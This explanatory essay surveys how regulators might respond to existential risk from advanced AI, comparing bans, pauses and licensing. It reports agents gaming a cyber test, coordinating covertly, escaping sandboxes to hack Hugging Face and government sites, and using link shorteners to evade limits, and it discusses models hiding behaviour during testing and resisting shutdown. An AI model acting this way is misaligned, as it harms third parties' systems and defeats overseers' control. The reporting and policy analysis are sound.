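# How national regulators should respond to existential risk from advanced AI under deep uncertainty

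## What regulators are asked to prevent and what they do not know

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future prospects. People could survive such damage but permanently lose control over AI, for example, or live under a regime that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Governments began responding publicly to such warnings only after the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. Its signers included more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability and proposed no policy. Critics, including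 Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should attend to the harms AI was already causing.

Much of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Bills and officials also use the word in other senses, some much broader.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic, but not existential unless the survivors could never rebuild. Statutes mostly address catastrophic rather than existential risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers "catastrophic" risk, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic" risk. OpenAI's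 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with both laws in mind, uses "systemic" for both kinds of risk.

The reasons for the lower bar are practical. Courts can count deaths and insurers can price them, but no court would exist after an extinction, so an authority could enforce a duty defined by that outcome only in advance, based on a forecast. The lower bar also lets legislators who think extinction is a fantasy vote with colleagues who fear it. A law against the smaller harm would probably also guard against the larger one if an AI system that escaped its developer's control caused some provable damage before anything worse. If the danger came with little warning, regulators would have no earlier damage to act on.

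### Two routes to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe follow one of two routes. The better known starts with how models are trained. Developers reward a modern model for outputs that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and what the training rewards can differ from what they wanted. The finished system may then pursue an aim its developers never intended. If the system is weak, this is a nuisance that engineers correct.

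The argument concerns what could happen once an AI system outperforms people at planning, hacking, persuasion and research. Being switched off or retrained would keep the system from achieving almost any aim, so if it planned well it would have reason to prevent both. It could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and access, or behave well until nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized the last possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the system succeeded, people could no longer correct it, and their survival would depend on what its aims required. Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. It could leave regulators less time to act after the first clear sign of trouble.

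Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent skeptic, rejects the middle of this argument. He holds that superintelligent machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. The usual reply is that a machine could resist being switched off without such a drive, because staying on is useful for almost any task. This gives a system with a fixed, far-reaching aim a reason to resist, but it does not show that training will produce systems that pursue any aim so consistently.

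On the other route, the system does what its user asks. A person, sect or state wants to kill on a vast scale but lacks the skill, and an AI model supplies it, most plausibly by helping to create a virus that is lethal and highly transmissible. The attackers release the virus, and the outbreak spreads faster than medicine can contain it. Most such attacks would be catastrophic but not existential, though a bad enough pathogen, or several at once, could in principle leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. Developers can hinder such attacks by refusing dangerous requests, monitoring use and screening customers. These measures offer little protection if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters.

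Regulators need to watch for the two routes at different points. Misuse depends mostly on who gets access to a model after release, while a system with unintended aims could do damage inside the company before any customer uses it.

### Four unknowns

Regulators routinely handle risks they can estimate, such as aircraft engine failure, because many engines have failed before and engineers broadly agree on why. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that would produce them, or on how to value the outcomes. AI meets all three conditions. It helps to consider each separately, because people who disagree about AI rules are often unsure of different things.

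Experts disagree about whether the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems' aims match their makers' intentions (alignment science), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). LeCun thinks the central argument for the danger is mistaken. Experts also disagree about when the danger could arrive, with answers ranging from the next few years to never.

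Regulators also do not know what form a catastrophe would take. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until something essential fails. The power to shut down a data center might help against an abrupt takeover but would do very little about the slow erosion of institutions.

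Finally, nobody knows whether a given rule would reduce the danger. A pause in one country might give safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful developer abroad take the lead. Compulsory tests might expose a dangerous model, or they might falsely reassure regulators about one that behaves well only during testing. This uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on everything else. A legislator who is convinced that AI threatens human survival can still vote against every bill on offer, and one who thinks the threat is remote can support a rule that imposes little burden and would help if the threat proved real.

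### What a regulator can do, and when

A regulator is a public body to which the law gives power to make or enforce rules in some field, as a medicines agency does for drugs. It can use only the powers that a legislature has given it. In the United States no mandatory national framework for AI companies existed when Scribner surveyed the field in September 2026; the federal government relied on a voluntary review that could give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. In the European Union the European Commission does the regulator's job for general-purpose models. The basic instruments are these:

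- Disclosure: a developer must publish its safety plans, test results and accidents, or file them with an authority.
- Testing: the developer, an outside auditor or a government laboratory must examine what a model can do and how it tends to behave.
- Licensing: a developer must get an authority's permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.
- Prohibition: nobody may build a specified kind of system.
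- Liability: a developer must pay for the harm its model causes, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm.
- Emergency order: an authority can make a developer halt or withdraw a model at once.

The US government has already used the last of these on leading models. According to Scribner, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Mythos later returned in a limited capacity, with added safeguards.

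Choosing when to act is as hard as choosing which policy to use. While a technology is young, few products and jobs depend on it and a government can steer it easily, but regulators know little about what will go wrong. By the time they know far more, firms, hospitals and armies have built on the technology and will resist changes to it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. He was not writing about superintelligence, but AI makes acting late more dangerous. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Regulators have also traditionally learned from accidents, which they cannot do if nobody recovers from the accident.

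OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes enacting the safeguards on which there is consensus now, learning from experience, and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. This works if the danger grows gradually and legislatures do return to strengthen the rules, but less well if capabilities jump or if a mild first law uses up the political will for a second.

### The incidents of 2026

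On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The disclosure gave legislators something more concrete to argue about.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller account. The company had reduced its models' safeguards for cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It meant to keep the agents (models that carry out long computer tasks independently) off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for each other in a shared internal service, passed on weaknesses they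 had found, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only after public release would not have covered it.

OpenAI traces most of the agents' activity to a small aim, cheating on the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept hacking because they had misjudged how OpenAI scored the test. The further hacking did not raise their scores.

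OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand the pattern in its agents' behavior, even though it had its own logs. One of its teams saw message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. The company connected its agents with the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A regulator drafting rules that spring could hardly have known to forbid this behavior.

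Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, found when the company searched its records, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company's first search missed one of the four, and a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the early incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

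On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported other cases on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the break-ins.

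OpenAI twice paused some of its own work. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause, its first over safety according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's internal safety rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1 and says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. A news report at the time, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), instead placed the decision within hours of OpenAI's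 September 25 disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI set the terms of both pauses and decided when to resume.

These accounts show that current models sometimes act outside the limits their developers set, and that agents can pool their efforts without being told to. They also support one step in the argument about unintended aims, since training had produced conduct that the developers did not want. They do not show a capacity to end human control. The agents were trying to get test answers and worked with safeguards lowered. Once OpenAI's staff understood the problem, they stopped the test runs and quarantined the model. In an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no "dangerous coherent goals" but did find a willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, which is much the same pattern.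 OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". How serious a warning it is depends on whether such abilities will grow faster than the means of containing them, and a handful of incidents cannot settle that. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies, although two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI case and published their own report.

Politicians proposed laws before the question was settled. By September, according to Scribner, the proposals before Congress included the Stop Rogue AI Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the AI Guardrails Act and a plan to ban superintelligence permanently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules tied to what models can do. President Trump, who according to Condon believes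 the fears are overblown, said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### Five answers

There are five competing positions on what a national regulator should do. Supporters of a ban want the law to forbid the development of superintelligence, at least until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Supporters of licensing would let development continue if each developer of the most advanced models first satisfies an authority that its system is safe enough. A third group would have the government acquire staff, information and the ability to test models now, and keep the strictest controls in reserve until the evidence justifies them. Advocates of resilience would focus on society's defenses, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, because they doubt that controlling AI development will work or that its benefits would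 justify its drawbacks. The fifth group would leave safety mainly to the companies' own commitments, outside auditors who check them, and courts that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

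## The case for banning superintelligence

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that drafts laws against superintelligence and takes them to legislators. Supporters of such laws argue that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control and nobody could undo a failure, so anyone who wants to build one should first have to prove that it is safe.

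### From ignorance to prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, argue the first two steps in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like today's methods. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can readily interpret, so developers cannot check what the finished system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favored ancestors who left many descendants and still produced people who use contraception. A system could likewise score well throughout training and pursue something else once it had more options. If its aims required energy and raw materials, and it could outwit everyone who objected, people would lose even if the system hated nobody.

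The second step of the argument is that developers cannot rely on trial and error to make superintelligence safe. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which its builders can test for years on the ground but cannot reach after launch. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to overpower anyone, and their safeguards would then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

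The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar view by thinking about power. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) opposes building both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He expects AGI to be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", meaning that the company or country that built it would lose control to it instead of gaining control through it. If governments came to believe this, they would have much less reason to race.

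The last step in the argument shifts the burden of proof to AI developers. Senator Bernie Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them keep making their products more advanced. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. But a rule like that creates a licensing system, which becomes a ban only if nobody can currently meet the burden. The whole case therefore depends on the first step.

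The strength of that step depends largely on what developers can learn from weaker systems. If the methods that control today's models also work on slightly stronger ones, developers can increase capability in small stages and stop when a method fails. Both sides can find support in the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's staff stopped the agents but needed nearly eight weeks to understand what the agents were doing. The comparison with natural selection is also looser than it looks, because developers can examine a model, retrain it and test it again. That is a good reason to doubt the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. But someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten could accept every step of the argument and still want the law to forbid the attempt.

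### Why supporters distrust tests and licenses

Safety tests show only how a model behaves while it is being tested. A model that could recognize a test and had reason to pass it would pass, whether or not it was safe. A clean result would therefore be weaker evidence of safety as models became more capable, and supporters of a ban fear that testing would reassure governments when the results were least reliable.

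Supporters of a ban also object to licensing because an authority needs a standard for judging applications, and they think nobody can write one for a superintelligent system. If they are right, an honest authority would have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban. A statutory ban would spare officials from defending each refusal against a company with billions of dollars at stake. It would also prevent them from approving a safe system, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks such a system is possible.

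A license required only for release would also miss internal research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A license required for training would cover them, so this objection applies only to licensing laws that take effect at release.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is also impatient with the companies' own promises. In a statement on the U.S. Senate website, he called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

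Supporters of a ban still need something like licensing for the systems it doesn't cover. Aguirre argues that governments must prohibit some things, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage the powerful general systems that already exist. He wants the prohibition to be clear and easy to verify, but expects managing existing systems to involve many gray areas and depend on strong institutions. The main American bill also combines prohibition with management.

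### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Sanders and Casar's outline of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, which it defines by its abilities relative to people or by its capacity to disempower humanity. The bill text also covers systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and use inside a company would count as deployment. The ban would therefore apply to investors as well as laboratories,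 and to research models that no customer ever sees. The sponsors themselves say that current models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are among the six traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are already developing, and the sponsors' own description makes that hard to dispute.

A separate pause would begin at once. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, whether or not anyone had found that advanced AI had become safer. This condition has no deadline, so Congress could prolong the pause for years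 by underfunding the department, while an administration that disliked the pause could end it by rushing out weak rules.

After the pause, the bill would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to get a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This licensing system would replace the pause, but the ban on superintelligence would remain in force.

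The department would sit in the cabinet, and a board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. Sanders and Casar would have it monitor frontier models throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By the supporters' own argument, that would probably be too late, because a real superintelligence could resist or copy itself elsewhere. The power makes more sense for a weaker prohibited system, whose files officials could still find and erase.

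Individuals who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so prosecutors would not need to prove that an engineer intended to build something forbidden. That would push developers to stay well within the rules, but it would also deter lawful research wherever the rules were unclear.

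Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. A national ban needs this international effort because, as Aguirre explains, developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an international agreement.

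Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

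In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors and have Britain lead negotiations toward an international agreement. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a private member's bill along these lines, with new criminal offenses and possible prison terms, but notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

### Casar's narrower ban

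In November Casar proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the next Congress and might even win Republican votes. Reason, which reports both remarks, notes that the day before the post METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

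*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization GovAI, sets out the worry behind such a ban, which is that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Because companies can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, which could help build better successors. GovAI calls the evidence for such a speedup preliminary.

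The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not think Anthropic's figures imply that an intelligence explosion is close. The highest level of automation on the company's scale still stood at zero. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task people can specify, because the work between tasks is hard to formalize. He also thinks this bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove it. He therefore calls the closed loop arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence itself, though this is not an endorsement of a ban.

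The narrower ban would let hospitals and software firms keep using the models they have, while targeting the process most likely to advance faster than a regulator can respond. Its effect would depend on the wording. Passing a rule now against AI that builds its successor without people would interrupt little current work, but a rule against AI that greatly speeds up research could halt much of what the leading laboratories do. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Enforcement would also need inspectors, because this work happens inside companies, where customers would not notice it.

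### Permanent bans, conditional bans and pauses

People often use "ban" and "pause" as if they were the same demand. They differ in what ends them.

- A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. The Sanders–Casar prohibition on superintelligence is one.
- A conditional ban lasts until something specified happens. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and other signers of a 2025 statement asked for a prohibition that would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.
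- A time-limited pause ends on a date. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Neither did.

A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill quotes the last two side by side, as though they supported a single policy.

A permanent ban and a conditional ban would initially forbid the same things, and a later Congress could repeal either. Under a conditional ban, however, somebody must decide when scientists agree and the public approves, and the 2025 statement does not name anyone to do so. AI companies would have every reason to influence that decision. A permanent ban avoids this problem because its opponents would have to win a new vote to lift it, even if the science had changed completely.

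A time-limited pause reverses the default, because development resumes when the pause expires unless somebody acts, whether or not anybody has learned anything. A six-month pause is useful if a government has a job that takes six months, such as recruiting testers, but nobody can promise to solve the control problem by a given date. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill falls between these types, because it has a clear purpose and ends when a working department opens. Not everyone who backs the bill seems to want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to a conditional ban.

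### The benefits a ban would forfeit

One objection to a ban is that it would lose the cures for diseases and much greater wealth that superintelligence might bring. Supporters reply that narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular kinds of task, can deliver most of these benefits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs".

Evidence supports the reply. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot plan a takeover, took far less computing to train than the bill's threshold and won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But drug development also involves reading papers, designing experiments and running trials, and general-purpose models help with that work in ways AlphaFold does not. Nobody has shown that specialized systems could supply "most" of what more capable general ones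 would, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the more capable systems do not exist and their output would have to be estimated.

The reply also fits some bans better than others. Aguirre's proposal would let people keep using today's general systems under supervision, but they would forgo whatever AGI and superintelligence might have added. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause new general models above 10^25 operations, and its rule on precursor traits could take current ones out of use. Patients and businesses would then lose benefits they already have. Narrow AI could replace some of those benefits, but the sponsors would need a much shorter list of traits to make the reply convincing.

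Suppose a ten-year ban held back treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, or ten million in total. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so, counting only them, the ban would save more lives than it lost in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800. If the treatments would have saved thirty million lives a year, the ban would have to lower that chance by more than about one in 27. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can supply the real ones under deep uncertainty. They do show that neither a large medical loss nor a small chance of extinction is enough to decide whether a ban is justified. A ban that moved the work to another country might not lower the chance of extinction at all.

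### Whether a pause would store up hardware

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a law stops large training runs while factories keep making AI chips, which companies can still use to run existing models. If the stock of chips doubled every year, developers would end a three-year pause with eight times as much hardware. They could then jump straight to a far larger model without building the intermediate ones, whose smaller failures might have taught them something. Researchers could also find more efficient training methods by working on models below the legal threshold, which would make the jump bigger.

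No government has imposed a long pause on AI, and OpenAI's pauses of about two weeks were too short to show what a long one would do. The effect of a long pause would depend on its design. Companies might order fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models, though demand for running existing models could keep chip factories busy. After the pause, an authority that approved each training run could insist on small steps, a protection that would be missing if the pause simply expired. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill might allow this, if the new department chose to use them that way.

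A government could also limit the hardware. Six months before the September superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed safety legislation. Sanders and Casar's outline of the later bill mentions export controls but no such domestic limit. Aguirre would build the control into the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster, or to run only a licensed amount of computing before its owner needed new permission. Such controls would do little about the many chips that companies have already installed without them.

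Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest controls. They want an international authority to monitor anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and they would outlaw publishing research on more efficient training methods. These measures would address both sources of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, more computing power and better training methods. They would also subject university laboratories and small firms to rules designed for the largest companies.

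A permanent ban has no planned end after which AI capabilities would jump. A large stock of idle or lightly used chips would still matter if a later Congress repealed the law, and it would make a secret training run easier if somebody decided to break it. The objection about stockpiled chips is therefore strongest against a short pause on training that leaves chip production alone.

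## The case for licensing advanced AI

Supporters of licensing agree with supporters of a ban that developers should carry the burden of proof, but they think some developers could meet it. An authority would decide separately whether each model was safe enough. It could accept some risk, as aviation authorities do when they approve airliners without proof that they will never crash.

### Two papers and what governments adopted

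*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the licensing proposal much of its present form. It argues that ordinary product rules suit frontier models badly because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies spread fast. It recommends that governments start with safety standards and compulsory reporting. They would add licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. The paper says licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

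Bengio, Hinton and colleagues put more emphasis on the burden of proof in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024, first circulated in 2023). They argued that governments should stop treating powerful models as "safe unless proven unsafe", because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. They also argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it until adequate protections exist.

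Western governments have mostly adopted the milder parts of these proposals. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California requires disclosure. Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). China comes closer to approval before release, since companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public, but its officials look mainly for forbidden content.

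### How a license would work

Licensing would begin before training. A company planning a run above some compute threshold would register it with the authority and explain how it would protect the finished model from theft. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development license could also require a risk assessment before the run and a register of safety incidents. They would start this early because thieves can steal a model before release, staff use it long before customers do, and some models are never sold. American law already regulates some research this way. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, and laboratories holding certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections.

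During training, auditors would test intermediate versions of the model. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to work on site from the start of development, with the right to examine a model's internals and retrain it. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to answer them, and auditors can find out by retraining it not to refuse. If an intermediate version crossed a limit fixed in advance, the developer would have to stop until the authority let it continue.

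The developer would then submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Officials would approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The law would also have to settle what happens if they miss their deadline. American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start human trials 30 days after filing unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. If an AI authority were short of staff, automatic approval would let developers release models without review, while automatic refusal would in effect pause releases without a vote by the legislature.

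A license could require the developer to limit the first release to a small group of customers, check the identity of people seeking help with virology, or prevent the model from spending money without a person's consent. After release, the developer would report incidents and repeat its risk assessment whenever somebody found that the model had a new ability.

The authority would withdraw the license if the danger proved greater than expected. The Commerce Department's June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggests that this can work for models that run on a company's own computers. Withdrawal would not retrieve the published parameters of an open-weight model, so permission to publish them is practically irrevocable and ought to require a much stronger safety case.

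### A safety case for a model that could help an attacker

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model through its website, and officials worry that the model could help somebody create a pandemic virus. Under the authority's limit, the release may add no more than one in 10,000 to the chance of a successful attack with such a virus over a year. The figures in this example are invented.

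The company's simplest argument would be that the model cannot help. It could recruit people with basic laboratory training, give half of them the model with its refusals removed and the other half only the internet, and set both groups harmless tasks that need similar skills. If both groups did equally badly, the company might need no further argument. In 2024, researchers including staff of the British government's AI safety institute published a template for this kind of argument, applied to hacking. Weak models pass easily. Bengio and colleagues count this as a political advantage, because people who disagree about how capable AI will become can support the same rule.

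Now suppose the group with the model does much better. The company has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop an attacker, and that takes several claims, each with its own evidence:

- About 100 people a year would seriously try. The evidence is estimates from police and intelligence agencies.
- Each would have a one in 10,000 chance of success with an unguarded model. The evidence is the laboratory trial, plus expert judgment about the steps it left out.
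- Filters on the model's answers stop 90% of these people. The evidence is the record of outside testers whom the company paid to beat the filters.
- Account monitoring catches 90% of those who get past the filters before they learn enough. The evidence is a set of staged attempts that the monitoring staff did not know about.
- Nobody steals the model, since a thief could switch off the other safeguards. The evidence is a security audit and simulated break-ins.

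If the first two claims are right, the risk from a model without safeguards is about one in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit. If the filters and monitoring also work as claimed, one attacker in 100 gets past both, and the risk falls to the limit.

Officials should then try to break the argument. The monitoring has to catch the people who beat the filters, who are probably the most skillful. If it catches only half of them, five attackers in 100 get through and the risk is five times the limit. So the company should test its monitoring on attempts that beat the filters. The number of tests also matters. If testers try 300 separate attacks and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 100 such attacks would succeed, and even that assumes that real attackers resemble the testers.

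The number of attackers is the weakest claim because nobody really knows it, and 1,000 attackers instead of 100 would raise the risk tenfold. An authority could demand a large margin of safety or restrict who may use the model. Either would be a judgment call, but officials could see which claim they were doubting.

A safety case is harder to make for a model that might escape control. Trials with volunteers can't measure that danger, and Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced models may behave differently when they are being tested. Supporters of a ban conclude that development should stop. Under licensing, officials would refuse to license that model but would still consider later applications, which might include better evidence, such as results from a reliable method for reading a model's aims from its internals.

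### Medicines and nuclear plants

Licensing is common in dangerous industries, and Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands, and stops if people come to harm. American nuclear regulators have traditionally issued one permit to build a plant and a separate license to run it, which is similar to licensing the development of an AI model separately from its release.

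The comparison is weaker on evidence. American regulators use a benchmark of roughly one in 10,000 a year for the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that chance because they have failure records for pumps, valves and generators and many thousands of reactor-years of experience. Frontier models have no comparable accident record. Many of the probabilities in an AI safety case would be expert opinion, and expressing them as numbers could make them look more certain than they are.

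AI models also change after approval. A pill approved in 2020 contains the same drug today, but developers often revise AI models and customers connect them to new tools, so a model may gain abilities it lacked when officials tested it. American medical-device law offers a partial solution, since it has let manufacturers get a plan of future changes approved in advance since 2022, without a new application for each change the plan covers. An AI authority could do the same for minor updates, though it would be hard to say in advance which updates are minor.

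A capable AI model might learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, which pills and reactors cannot do. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests, but engineers had written it to do so. Bengio and colleagues list the potential to behave adversarially among the things that set AI apart from other regulated technologies. That potential is a reason to license AI, but also a reason to expect licensing to work less well.

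### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the binding regime closest to licensing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

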